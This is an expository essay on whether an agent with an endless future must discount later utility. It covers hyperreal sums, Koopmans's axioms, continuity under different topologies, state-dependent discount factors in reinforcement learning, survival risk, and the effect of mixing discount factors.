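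An agent's choice between two streams can depend on which ultrafilter we pick. The lead of (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) over (c, 2, 0, 2, ...) alternates between 2 − c and −c. If the odd positions are large, the lead counts as 2 − c, so the agent chooses the first stream whenever c is below 2. If the even positions are large, the lead counts as −c, so the agent chooses the second whenever c is above 0. Jonsson's axioms allow a preference for the first stream only if c is at most 1, and for the second only if c is at least 1. Whichever ultrafilter we pick, the agent violates these axioms for some values of c.

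Ord suggests averaging the results over ultrafilters, since intuitively half of them make the odd positions large. For 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ..., the average of ω/2 + ½ and −ω/2 is ¼. Discounting the terms and letting the discount factor approach 1 gives the same value. In the two-cycle example, averaging gives 1 − c, which agrees with average overtaking and the limit-discounted criterion. But Ord says a suitable average is hard to define in general, and he leaves it as a possibility. If it worked, the theory would be closer to criteria that already give an answer in these cases without an ultrafilter.

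### Which axioms the hyperreal sum meets

Ord claims that his method satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, and both are easy to check. If one stream is better at some step and worse at none, its partial sums are higher from that step on, and those positions form a large set. Rearranging finitely many steps leaves the partial sums the same from some point on, so the total does not change. The method also satisfies additivity, because the partial sums of two streams add position by position.

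Stationarity fails once we pick an ultrafilter. Suppose we compare (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) with a stream of 0s. The partial sums of the first stream are 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., so it is better if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions and equally good if it contains the set of even positions. If we put a 0 in front of both streams, the partial sums become 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., and the first stream is now better in the even case and equally good in the odd case. For every ultrafilter, adding the same first step to both streams therefore either creates a preference or removes one.

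A reader makes the same objection in a comment on Schmied's *A personal update on infinite ethics*, a favorable response to Ord from the following year. The reader compares (1, −1, 2, −2, ...) with (−1, 1, −2, 2, ...). Depending on the ultrafilter, the two are either equally good or infinitely far apart, and putting a 0 in front of both switches between these results. The first stream's only advantage is that its good steps come slightly earlier. The reader concludes that a theory meant to avoid discounting gives timing infinite importance, where discounting would find only a finite difference. This objection is strong against using one ultrafilter but weaker against Ord's preferred view, on which the comparison has no definite answer with or without the added 0.

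When utility grows over time, delay can lower the total on every ultrafilter. Putting a 0 in front of (1, 2, 3, ...) gives (0, 1, 2, 3, ...), which lowers the total by ω. Ord replies that any theory with a Pareto condition must treat the delayed stream as worse, because subtracting 1 from every step of the original gives the same stream.

Schmied worries that infinite rearrangements change the total. He comes to think this follows from rejecting the idea that two infinite collections are the same size whenever we can match their members one to one. He argues that anyone who wants a finite improvement to make an infinite future better must reject that idea, whether or not they use hyperreal numbers. Another reader objects that the theory can favor moving people around and making everyone worse off. Suppose one person lives at each step, and one person in every hundred has a utility of 1 while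 the rest have 0. If we rearranged them so that ninety-nine of every hundred steps had a 1, then took 0.1 from everyone, the total would rise from about 0.01ω to about 0.89ω, although every person would be worse off.

That objection is serious for ethics, where people matter and their order in time seems arbitrary. It is weaker for an agent concerned with its own utility over time. Moving the agent's good steps closer together changes how often it is well off, and the steps have a natural order in time, starting from the present. Ord makes a similar contrast with space, where the total depends on where we start adding and no starting point is physically special.

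Ord lists further difficulties with the theory and presents it as incomplete for reasons like these. He has no principled reason to stop the sum at ω, since a sum up to ω/2 would also include every finite step, and there is no smallest infinite hyperreal at which to stop. The method also cannot directly add up steps that are themselves infinitely valuable. The natural total for a stream with a utility of ω at every step is ω², but (1, 3, 5, ...) already has that total and is worse at every step. Ord also leaves probabilities with infinite expected values partly unresolved.

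Despite these difficulties, the basic trade is better by ω − 101 whichever ultrafilter we use, so hyperreal totals make the long-run argument more precise without weakening it. Ord accepts that a small gain for every future generation is better than a large gain for our own. To avoid excessive demands, he suggests that morality might sometimes permit people to choose the worse option. This does not help with an agent that always takes the option with the highest total, since it will accept any finite loss to secure the gain.

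## Axioms from which discounting follows

Ord keeps the long-run conclusion by letting a stream have an infinite total. We can instead require every stream to have an ordinary finite value, and ask which agents can satisfy this. In the best-known result of this kind, the economist Tjalling Koopmans proved in 1960 that an agent with an endless future must discount if it meets a few conditions, none of which is about impatience.

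*Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) quotes Koopmans's own account of his work. He was looking for postulates that would allow a sharp definition of impatience, and had not set out to defend discounting. He studied a single consumer, whom he gave an endless future to avoid the complications of ageing and a finite life. A slightly stronger continuity condition was enough to prove that the consumer must be impatient, at least in some comparisons, which he called a "surprising result".

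### Five conditions on a ranking

HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists the conditions of 1960. In plain words, they are:

1. Continuity: a slight change in a stream changes its utility only slightly.
2. Sensitivity: a change at the first step alone sometimes makes a difference.
3. Independence: whatever two streams share, either at the first step or at all later steps, does not affect how they compare.
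4. Stationarity: putting the same first step in front of two streams does not change their ranking.
5. Boundedness: some stream is at least as good as every other, and some stream is at least as bad.

These conditions apply to a utility function, so Koopmans assumed that every stream has a real-number utility. In a 1972 version, which Lauwers describes, he started from a ranking of streams instead. He extended independence to the first two steps together and replaced boundedness with monotonicity, which requires that a stream at least as good as another at every step is at least as good overall. The ranking must cover every bounded stream. As in Diamond's theorem, two streams are close if the largest gap between them at any step is small.

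Only the discounted sum satisfies Koopmans's 1972 conditions. He did not think the independence condition was realistic, but assumed it to make the problem manageable.

### From the axioms to a discount factor

Independence lets us write the agent's utility as a sum over steps. Suppose one extra meal at step 0 is worth as much to the agent as two extra meals at step 1. By independence, this stays true whatever happens at steps 2, 3 and so on. We can therefore measure what happens at each step on a common scale, give each step some weight, and add up the results.

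So far, the weights could be any list of positive numbers. Stationarity ties them together, and Anchugina (2015), in *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, gives a short proof for streams of finite length. Take two streams of three steps and add the same outcome to both, either before the first step or after the last. If the shared outcome comes first, the other steps have the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. If it comes last, they have w₀, w₁ and w₂. In Anchugina's version, stationarity says that both ways of adding the outcome give the same ranking. Two lists of weights can rank all streams alike only if one list is a multiple of the other, so

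w₁ = γw₀, w₂ = γw₁ and w₃ = γw₂

for a single number γ. If we set the first weight to 1, the weights are 1, γ, γ² and γ³.

The conditions used so far allow γ to be any positive number. It can be 1, or it can be 1.1, in which case the agent cares more about later steps than earlier ones.

Endless streams remove this freedom. Write V(u) for the value of a stream u, and let the stream of zeros have the value 0. Independence and stationarity then give

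V(u₀, u₁, u₂, ...) = u₀ + γV(u₁, u₂, u₃, ...)

We can apply this to the stream (1, 1, 1, ...), which is the same stream again once its first step has passed. Its value V must satisfy

V = 1 + γV

An endless stream of 1s has a value V that satisfies V = 1 + γV, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, V is 10. With γ = 1, the equation becomes V = 1 + V, which has no real solution. With γ = 1.1, V is −10, which violates monotonicity because it makes a stream of 1s worse than a stream of zeros. Therefore γ must be below 1.

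Every step of this derivation except the last allows equal weights. The last step rules them out using only the fact that the stream of 1s has a finite value. In the 1972 version, this fact follows from continuity and monotonicity, which together guarantee that a real-valued function can represent the ranking.

The long-run argument is also incompatible with a finite value. If a gain of 1 at every later step has a finite value, then some finite loss outweighs it, and the agent will refuse to accept that loss in exchange for the gain. Someone who accepts the long-run argument must therefore reject at least one of Koopmans's conditions, and needs to say which one is wrong.

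### Impatience as an assumption

With a finite number of steps, every total is finite and equal weights cause no trouble. To get γ below 1 in that setting, Anchugina adds an axiom that she calls impatience. If outcome a is better than outcome b, the agent prefers to have a first and b second. In terms of utilities, this says

u(a) + γu(b) > u(b) + γu(a)

which is the same as (1 − γ)(u(a) − u(b)) > 0, so γ is below 1. This is a fair way to describe an impatient agent, but it gives nobody a reason to become one.

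Anchugina has a convergence axiom for endless streams. Suppose we improve one step of any stream by any amount, however small, and replace everything after step T with a fixed neutral outcome. The axiom requires the agent to find the new stream at least as good as the old one if T is large enough. For example, suppose the old stream is (1, 1, 1, ...) and the new one has 1.01 at step 0, then 1s, then zeros from some step on. An agent with γ = 0.99 accepts the new stream if the zeros start at step 917 or later. An agent with γ = 1 never accepts it, because it would lose an endless series of 1s for a single gain of 0.01. The axiom therefore rules out equal weights without explicitly assuming impatience.

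HET Website tries to make impatience intuitive without an axiom of this sort. If we put the same first step in front of both (3, 3, 3, ...) and (2, 3, 3, ...), the delayed streams have one more step in common. The idea is that the difference between them should therefore be smaller, so a gain of 1 should matter less at step 1 than at step 0. But for an agent that weights all steps equally, the difference is exactly 1 in both comparisons. The extra shared step makes the difference smaller only as a proportion, and the intuition gives us no reason to care about proportions.

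HET Website also treats sensitivity as central. It argues that a planner who does not discount must ignore what happens to any single generation, because infinitely many others outweigh it. This is true of the average criterion but not of overtaking, so an agent that does not discount can remain sensitive to each generation if it does not require every stream to have a finite value.

### Which streams are close together

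The usual objection to Koopmans's theorem is that its continuity axiom implicitly assumes impatience. Whether it does depends on the topology, the rule for when a sequence of streams approaches another stream.

Under the product topology, a sequence of streams converges to a stream if it converges at each step separately. Let e_N be the stream that is 0 before step N and 1 from step N on. At any given step, e_N is 0 once N is large enough, so e_N converges to the stream of zeros as N grows.

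Suppose an agent prefers a single gain of 0.001 today to nothing. If its ranking is complete and continuous in this sense, it must also prefer that gain to e_N for every large enough N. Otherwise e_N would be at least as good as the gain for arbitrarily large N, and then the limit, which is nothing, would be at least as good too. The agent therefore turns down an endless gain of 1 per step, if it starts late enough, to get 0.001 now. With γ = 0.99, this happens from N = 1,146 onwards.

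Continuity in the product topology makes an agent what economists call myopic: a gain that starts late enough does not reverse the agent's preference, even if the gain then lasts forever. Donald Brown and Lucinda Lewis studied myopia in 1981, in work that Arrow recommended as a more general treatment of Koopmans's argument. Because continuity in this topology already limits patience, it cannot give an agent that does not discount an independent reason to start.

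Koopmans's 1972 theorem uses the sup norm, which measures the distance between two streams by the largest gap at any step. The stream e_N is therefore at distance 1 from the stream of zeros however late it starts, so the argument about the gain of 0.001 does not apply.

An agent can in fact meet this kind of continuity without being myopic. Lauwers describes a rule from Chichilnisky that combines a discounted sum with a term for a stream's behaviour in the limit. For instance, we could value a stream that has a long-run average at

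(discounted sum with γ = 0.9) + 5 × (long-run average)

The value of e_N never falls below 5, however large N is. But this agent violates stationarity. It prefers a single gain of 15.3 at step 0 to a gain of 1 at every step, which is worth 10 + 5 = 15. If we put a 0 in front of both streams, the single gain is worth 13.77 and the lasting gain is worth 9 + 5 = 14, so the preference reverses. Continuity under the sup norm alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the weight of the far future shrinks to zero. Koopmans's theorem combines it with stationarity to get that result.

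The agent in this example also refuses to give up 100 for a gain of 1 at every later step, because those gains together are worth only 14 to it. An agent can therefore care about the future, however distant, without being committed to accepting every finite loss, however large, for its sake.

### For and against continuity

Koopmans defended continuity by arguing that a small change in a prospect should not drastically change its rank. An undiscounted agent violates this in a way that would matter in practice. It would give up a million units of utility to gain a billionth of a unit per step, but nothing for a gain of zero per step. The difference between those gains might be too small for any instrument to detect, yet the agent's whole decision depends on it. Continuity also guarantees a utility function, which allows stronger mathematics, although Lauwers points out that this is no advantage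 if nobody can construct the ranking the function represents.

The reply is that a billionth per step is not a small change if it lasts forever and every step counts in full. Lauwers calls continuity "manipulable" because we can make a ranking continuous or discontinuous by choosing how to measure distance. Under the discrete topology, the extreme case, no stream is close to any other, so every ranking is continuous. A less trivial choice is to add up the gaps at all steps. A constant stream of one billionth is then infinitely far from the stream of zeros, and the overtaking criterion is continuous. Svensson's complete ranking, which treats all steps equally and satisfies strong Pareto, also meets a very weak continuity condition.

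Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues (2007), in *Continuity and Egalitarianism in the Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, cite Svensson, Donald Campbell, Lauwers and Tomoichi Shinotsuka for the finding that some impossibility results depend entirely on the topology. They explain that more sequences converge in a coarser topology, so continuity places more constraints on the ranking. The product topology is coarser than the sup norm topology, which is why it forces myopia so directly.

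The same work also strengthens the case for continuity. Hara and colleagues consider linear topologies, in which adding streams and multiplying them by a number are continuous operations. In every such topology, the constant stream of ε approaches the stream of zeros as ε shrinks to zero. An undiscounted agent that accepts long-run trades prefers the constant stream of ε to (1, 0, 0, ...) for every positive ε, but prefers (1, 0, 0, ...) to the stream of zeros. It therefore violates continuity in all linear topologies, not just under the sup norm. To avoid this result, the agent has to deny that an endless stream of equal gains approaches no gain at all as the size of each gain shrinks to zero.

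An agent that weights all times equally has a good reason to deny this, since each of those streams has an infinite total. The agent must then accept a sudden jump in its preferences at zero, which violates continuity but does not mean that the agent has contradicted itself.

### Arrow's crushing answer

Arrow took the theorem to be stronger than that. In a lecture published in 1999, which Chichilnisky and colleagues quote, he asked why we should not give up time preference, and replied that Koopmans had given "a crushing answer". Chichilnisky and colleagues distinguish two arguments in Arrow's work, a strong one that failing to discount leads to a logical inconsistency and a weak one that it demands too much saving.

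Arrow admitted that the strong argument seems obscure, and restated it with his example of an investment that only the first generation can make. But the restatement is the weak argument taken to its limit. The example contains no inconsistency. It shows that an undiscounted planner would save almost everything, and we can conclude that only if the planner's ranking makes sense.

Chichilnisky and colleagues answer the strong argument by narrowing the range of futures the planner has to rank. If each person's utility is bounded and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, total expected utility is finite, and a planner can give everyone equal weight. They also think Koopmans and Diamond meant their results to apply to a consumer's own future, not to relations between generations, and report that Diamond has since said so. That reading helps a planner who wants to be fair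 to future people, but it doesn't help the agent in the long-run argument, because Koopmans's original case was a single consumer with an endless future.

Koopmans had an ethical preference for treating generations equally, but gave it up because it conflicted with his other postulates. In his Nobel lecture, he called discounting "perhaps a pity, but not a sin," since it only denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption at our expense.

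Lauwers thinks the fault in discounting may be more serious. He imagines a forest that people can either harvest sparingly, which gives every generation a utility of 0.25, or save for later and then destroy. Under the second plan, the first n generations get 0.1 each, the next n get 1 each, and everyone after them gets nothing. A discounting planner who can choose n always chooses to destroy the forest, because the best such plan has a discounted average of about 0.3025, against 0.25 for the sustainable harvest. The planner chooses an n of about 79 at γ = 0.99 and about 7,985 at γ = 0.9999, so a more patient planner still destroys the forest, only later. All four undiscounted criteria favor the sustainable harvest.

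Koopmans's axioms also leave open how much to discount. They permit both of the annual discount factors that Lauwers compares, 0.9862 and 0.9737, which correspond to rates of 1.4% and 2.7%. A benefit in 200 years would have to be about 16 units at the lower rate, or 206 at the higher one, to justify giving up one unit now.

### Discounts that depend on the situation

Koopmans's agent ranks fixed streams, but an artificial agent usually chooses actions whose results are uncertain. Researchers commonly give such agents one fixed discount factor, mostly for practical reasons. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) derives a more flexible rule from what rationality requires of an agent.

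Pitis has the agent rank pairs of a starting state and a policy. Four of his seven axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory, which allow a utility function to represent preferences between lotteries. One of these, independence, requires that mixing the same third option into two lotteries does not change which is better, so it concerns chances and not time steps. The other three axioms are specific to decisions over time.

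- If two policies would produce the same behaviour from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks its plans for what to do after an action in the same way before and after it takes the action.
- Horizon continuity: suppose the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another. As n grows, the utility of doing this approaches the utility of following the first policy forever.

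Dynamic consistency produces the discount. Before the agent takes action a in state s, it has a utility for each plan "take a, then follow policy Π". After the action, it has an expected utility for following Π from whatever state comes next. These two functions must rank all policies, and all lotteries over policies, in the same way. In expected utility theory, this is possible only if one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

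U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility of Π from the next state)

The constant R is the reward and the multiple Γ is the discount factor. Koopmans derived a single γ because his streams contained only the utility at each step. Here Γ can vary with the state and action.

Pitis illustrates the difference with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can drop to the next one down but cannot climb back. The second column of the table gives utilities that the agent might assign to some of its options. The third gives the values we get if we fix γ at 0.9 and choose rewards to match as many of these utilities as possible.

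| Route | Assigned utility | Value with γ fixed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Start on the middle path and drop at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, walk one step, then drop | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the high path and drop twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the high path, walk one step, then drop twice | 60 | 60 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |

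The fixed discount factor gives the last two routes the wrong values and reverses their order. Any other γ below 1 would also reverse it. One step on the middle path followed by a route worth 80 has to be worth 70, so the reward for that step is 70 − 80γ. One step on the high path followed by a route worth 70 has to be worth 60, so the reward for that step is 60 − 70γ. The first reward exceeds the second by 10(1 − γ), which is positive, so walking the middle path forever must have a higher value than walking the high path forever.

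A variable discount can fit all seven utilities. For example, a step on the high path can have a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5. Staying on the high path forever is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and leaving after one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60.

Pitis proves that for every fixed discount factor γ in [0, 1), there is a reward function under which the agent's optimal policy remains optimal and has the same value. The fixed discount factor gives wrong values only to suboptimal policies. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour therefore cannot work out the agent's patience without already knowing its rewards.

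### Discount factors above 1

Pitis's Γ can exceed 1 in some states. Suppose the agent on the high path slips down to the middle path half of the time, and a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 1.2. If the agent slips, it drops to the low path at the next step, which is worth 80. The utility U of trying to stay on the high path then satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80)

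so U is 182.5. If the agent never slipped, its discounted rewards would add up to infinity, but the probability of never slipping is zero. Each further step on the high path has a weight of only 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 in the expectation, so the total is finite.

Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had earlier derived similar formulas with a discount factor of at most 1. They assumed that every sequence of states and actions has a utility within fixed bounds. If some step multiplied later utility by more than 1, repeatedly adding that step to the front of a sequence would make the utility grow without bound. Pitis objects that some of these sequences can never occur. A chess program, for instance, doesn't need to evaluate a game in which one player makes the same opening move at every turn.

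This makes the discount factor depend partly on which futures an agent must be able to rank, as it did in Chichilnisky and colleagues' reply to Arrow. But horizon continuity rules out an agent that earns rewards forever and weights them equally. Suppose it earns 1 per step under one policy and 0 under another. If it follows the first for n steps and then switches, its total is n, which has no finite limit as n grows. Tasks that are certain to end can have γ = 1, because their totals stay finite. Pitis describes horizon continuity as a mild form of impatience, so he does not derive long-run discounting from premises that are neutral about time.

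### Axioms that allow equal weights

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising a sum of rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out what conditions an agent's preferences must satisfy for this to hold. They start from preferences between lotteries over finite histories, which are lists of what the agent observed and did. They add one axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference, to the four axioms of expected utility.

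The new axiom concerns what happens when we put a transition t, meaning one observation and one action, in front of a history. It requires that this multiply the difference in utility between any two histories by a number γ(t). Although the axiom is about sizes of differences, we can state it as indifference between two lotteries. When γ(t) is 1, the agent must be indifferent between these fair coin tosses:

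- heads gives t followed by history A, and tails gives history B
- heads gives t followed by history B, and tails gives history A

The transition t occurs with probability ½ in both cases, which differ only in which history it delays. An agent with γ(t) = 1 is indifferent to which history is delayed, even if it much prefers A to B. For other values of γ(t), the axiom uses a biased coin that gives the delayed history probability 1/(1 + γ(t)).

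If we let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, the axiom becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

where r(t) is the utility of t alone. This gives us a way to find γ(t) from the agent's preferences. If a transition is worth 10 by itself and 19 when it happens twice in a row, γ(t) is 0.9. If the repeated transition is worth 20, γ(t) is 1.

Bowling and colleagues, like Pitis, let the discount factor vary, but they restrict it to values from 0 to 1 inclusive. A weaker condition, which requires only that two histories keep their ranking when the same transition t is put in front of both, also allows values above 1. Equal weights require a stronger condition. The discount factor γ(t) is 1 for every transition t exactly when replacing one opening history with another never changes the agent's ranking of lotteries over what follows, even when other outcomes are mixed in.

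The axiom still excludes some goals. Suppose an agent wants to take different actions in two successive states, but does not care which action comes first. Whether the second action is good depends on the first, and no value of γ(t) can represent that preference unless the agent's state records its previous action.

Equal weights are possible here because the axioms apply only to finite histories, whose totals are always finite. Bowling and colleagues add a separate rule for comparing policies that run forever. Under this rule, one policy is at least as good as another if the agent weakly prefers its first n steps to the other's for every n from some point on. They describe this as a simple way, among several, to handle endless sequences. When γ = 1, the rule is a form of overtaking.

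An agent of this kind therefore accepts the long-run argument. It can rank any two finite histories, but because overtaking is incomplete, it cannot rank some endless ones, such as (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and (1, 2, 0, 2, ...).

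## Uncertain end dates, mixed discount factors and endless delay

The long-run argument assumes that the agent's future has no end. Most agents can't be sure of this, since a robot can break down and a person can die. Utility at a step the agent never reaches is worth nothing to it, so even an agent with γ = 1 must consider how likely it is to reach each later step.

### Constant and falling risks

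Like the robot that might break down, an agent that doesn't discount but survives each step with probability p makes the same choices as an agent that is certain to live forever and has discount factor p. For this reason, Shwartz (2021), in *Death and Discounting*, treats the discount factor as a model of a random lifetime. With p = 0.99, the agent won't accept a loss of 100 now for a gain of 1 at every later step, even though it has no pure time preference and there is no limit on how long it might survive.

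The risk can change over time. The table compares a constant risk with two that fall. The last column gives the most an agent would give up for 1 more unit at every later step.

| Chance of reaching step t | Risk of stopping just before step 1, 9 and 99 | Expected total at 1 per step | Most the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99ᵗ | 1%, 1%, 1% | 100 | 99 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 50%, 10%, 1% | infinite | no limit |
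| 1/(t + 1)² | 75%, 19%, 2% | about 1.64 | about 0.64 |

In all three cases, the chance of reaching step t goes to zero, so the agent is certain to stop eventually. But when that chance is 1/(t + 1), the expected total is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ..., which grows without limit, though very slowly. It reaches about 5.2 after 100 steps and 14.4 after a million.

An agent that maximises expected total utility will then give up any finite amount of utility for the gain, and will almost always end up worse off. If it gives up 100, it recovers that amount only if it reaches step 100, which has a probability of 1 in 101. If it gives up a million, the probability is about 1 in a million. In the expected total, a few extremely long lives make up for the losses in all the others. The gain is not lasting in the strict sense, since its expected size shrinks towards zero. Accepting the trade still ranks higher than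 refusing it under overtaking, average overtaking and the limit-discounted criterion. The average criterion ranks the two equally, because the expected gain per step averages out to zero in the long run.

A small difference in distant risks can determine whether the expected total is finite or infinite. By step 99, the two risks are 1% and 2%, and both continue to fall towards zero. Yet the agent facing the lower risk will give up any finite amount, while the other won't give up even 1. In general, if the risk at a late step t is close to c/t, the expected total is infinite when c is below 1 and finite when c is above 1. An agent can't learn which case it is in by surviving for a while, because the answer depends on risks it hasn't yet faced.

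The agent with chances of 1/(t + 1)² becomes more patient as it survives. Once it has reached step 100, a gain of 1 at every later step is worth about 100.5, so it would now accept an immediate loss of 100 to get that gain. Its preferences between plans stay the same, because surviving multiplies all its remaining chances by the same number. This meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency.

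### An unknown risk

Ord points out that even a constant risk can lead to an infinite expected lifetime if the agent doesn't know how large the risk is. Suppose the agent thinks every constant risk h between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Its chance of reaching step t is the average of (1 − h)ᵗ over all values of h, which is 1/(t + 1). Each step it survives is evidence that its risk is low, so the risk it expects at the next step falls from ½ to ⅓, then to ¼ and so on. The expected lifetime is still infinite if the possible risks range only from 0 up to some smaller maximum. Ord compares this to the economist Martin Weitzman's finding that uncertainty about a discount rate produces an effective rate that declines over time towards the lowest rate considered plausible.

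The infinite expectation comes entirely from risks close to zero. If the agent is sure that its risk is at least 1% but otherwise has the same beliefs, it expects to live for only about 4.7 steps. If the minimum is one in a million, it expects about 13.8 steps. For the gain to be worth 100, the minimum would have to be around 10⁻⁴⁴. An agent that will accept any finite loss for this reason is therefore relying on beliefs about risks far too small to measure.

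### A chance that the future never ends

Suppose instead that the agent gives some positive probability q to a future with no end. Its expected gain is then at least q at every later step, so the gain is lasting in the strict sense. If q is one in a million, the agent expects to recover a loss of 100 within 100 million steps. A smaller q delays the point at which the agent expects to come out ahead, but doesn't prevent it unless q is zero or the agent has a rule for ignoring small probabilities.

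Tarsney and Wilkinson observe that the mere possibility of an infinite future also makes the expected total of every option infinite or undefined. They avoid this by comparing two options before adding anything up. Applied to time steps, their principle works as follows:

1. For each step and each amount of utility, take the probability of getting that amount at that step under the first option, and subtract the probability under the second.
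2. Multiply each difference by the amount of utility.
3. Add up the results. If the sum is positive or infinite whatever order we add them in, the first option is better.

If both options give the same chances of each outcome at a step, that step doesn't affect the comparison between them. The agent can therefore choose between 5 units now and 3 at the next step without evaluating an endless future that neither choice affects.

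The principle also ranks some options with endless effects. In one of Tarsney and Wilkinson's examples, one option gives a 50% chance of an endless series of 1s and the other a 51% chance. The second is better by 0.01 at every step, so the difference adds up to infinity, and no finite bonus could make the first option better. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that such theories are "fanatical", in that any shift of probability towards an infinitely better outcome outweighs every finite consideration. They consider avoiding this by ignoring very small probabilities, but think the drawbacks are worse.

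If the endless series is (1, −1, 1, −1, ...), the principle can't rank a 51% chance of it against a 50% chance, because the sum depends on the order of the terms. Tarsney and Wilkinson write about value spread over people and places as well as times, where there may be no natural order. A single agent's steps do come in an order, and average overtaking treats this series as worth ½, so the extra 1% chance is worth 0.005.

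They also report a conflict between two principles that seem equally safe. The first is that raising the expected utility of every step makes a prospect better, and the second is that replacing every possible outcome with a better one does. The principles conflict in a game where, at the start, the agent tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the agent gains 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 3 at step n and loses 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 at step n + 1, so it always loses 1 unit in total. But its expected utility at step n is 1/2ⁿ, which is positive from step 1 on. An agent that compares expected utilities step by step will therefore play a game that it is certain to lose. The large stakes are not essential, since we could spread each gain and loss over many steps.

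### Larger and smaller infinite expectations

Tarsney and Wilkinson set aside prospects whose expected value is infinite even though every possible outcome is finite. One example is a life with a 1/(t + 1) chance of lasting to time t. Ord gives these prospects hyperreal values. If ω is the sum of an endless series of 1s, this life is worth roughly log ω, which Ord calls a "lesser infinity". It is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω.

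A probability q of an endless series of 1s is worth qω, which is greater than any infinity of a lower order than ω, however small q is. Suppose an agent can choose either a billion units per step for as long as it survives, where its chance of surviving to step t is 1/(t + 1), or a one-in-a-billion chance of 1 unit per step forever. On Ord's theory the second option is infinitely better, although its expected running total takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ steps to overtake that of the first. Ord acknowledges that his theory is fanatical too. It also violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, unless we allow infinitesimal probabilities.

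Another difficulty is that a prospect can be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. The agent would exchange a guaranteed trillion steps for the life with chances of 1/(t + 1), even though that life has an even chance of ending after one step and is certain to end after finitely many. But any finite value for that life seems too low. If the agent valued it at 10, the same life cut off after 12,367 steps would already be worth more than that. Ord makes both points about the St Petersburg gamble, a classic game with an infinite expected prize. His best guess is that we should stop requiring a prospect to be worth no more than its best outcome. An agent that keeps the requirement has to give up maximising expected totals in such cases, so this argument for the long-run conclusion no longer applies to it.

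### Mixing two discount factors

An agent may also be unsure which discount factor is right. Suppose it gives equal credence to 0.9 and 0.99 and averages the weights that they imply, so that step t has a weight of

½ × 0.9ᵗ + ½ × 0.99ᵗ

| Step | Combined weight | Share of the weight due to 0.99 | Discount factor for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.945 |
| 10 | 0.627 | 72% | 0.965 |
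| 50 | 0.305 | 99% | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.183 | 99.99% | 0.990 |

The higher discount factor dominates in the far future because the weight from the lower one shrinks much faster. A gain of 1 at every later step is worth 54 to this agent, the average of its values under the two factors, 9 and 99. If the agent had instead used the average discount factor, 0.945, the gain would have been worth only about 17.

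If the agent gives even 1% credence to γ = 1, the weight of a later step never falls below 0.01, and the agent will accept any finite loss for a lasting gain. But this depends on how we scale the different discount factors' weights. The calculation above gives each discount factor the same weight at step 0. We could instead give each the same total weight over all steps, by multiplying its weights by 1 − γ. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the gain is then worth about 17. The value γ = 1 then gets no weight at any step, and the long-run conclusion doesn't follow. When the discount factors represent rival views about how much the future matters, it is hard to say which scale is right.

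The problem doesn't arise when the discount factors are chances of survival, because probabilities already have a common scale. On this reading, Shwartz finds that a sum of several discounted totals generally describes a process with partial information rather than one with several time scales. In our example, the agent doesn't know whether its chance of surviving each step is 0.9 or 0.99, and each step it survives is evidence for 0.99. If it is still running at step 10, its credence in 0.99 should have risen from 50% to 72%, as in the table.

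The best policy may therefore depend on the date for a while. *Markov decision processes with exponentially representable discounting* (2009) proves that, for a class of discount functions that extends the exponential kind, processes with finitely many states and actions have optimal policies that stop depending on the date after some step N. For example, an agent with our mixture takes the factor of 0.9 into account early on, and later it can follow a policy that is best for 0.99.

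### Planners who may change their minds

Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, studies planners who disagree about how to weigh the future but admit that they may change their views. Each planner judges the present by their own theory and gives some weight to rival theories when judging later times. They still favour different theories, but all agree on the discount rate for the very long run.

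Suppose one planner gives the next step's welfare a total weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.99. If each assigns 10% of that weight to welfare as the other planner would judge it, both have a long-run discount factor of about 0.953. If the share is 1%, the common factor is about 0.981, and at 0.1% it is about 0.989. In the online appendix, Millner proves that the common factor approaches the most patient planner's as the weight on rival views shrinks to zero, but if that weight is exactly zero, the first planner keeps a factor of 0.9 forever.

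The planners agree because they could change their minds many times before the far future arrives. As the number of possible changes grows, a planner's starting view matters less, and only the weight that fades most slowly remains. A planner need not give weight to every rival directly, as long as a chain of influence passes through all of them.

This favours patience, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to stop discounting. Millner assumes that each planner's weights on future welfare add up to less than 1, which guarantees that the common discount factor is below 1.

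### Work tomorrow

Combining discount factors can also lead an agent to break its plans. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5 per day. A day of work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

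| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day, it faces the same four options with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, the worst plan in the table.

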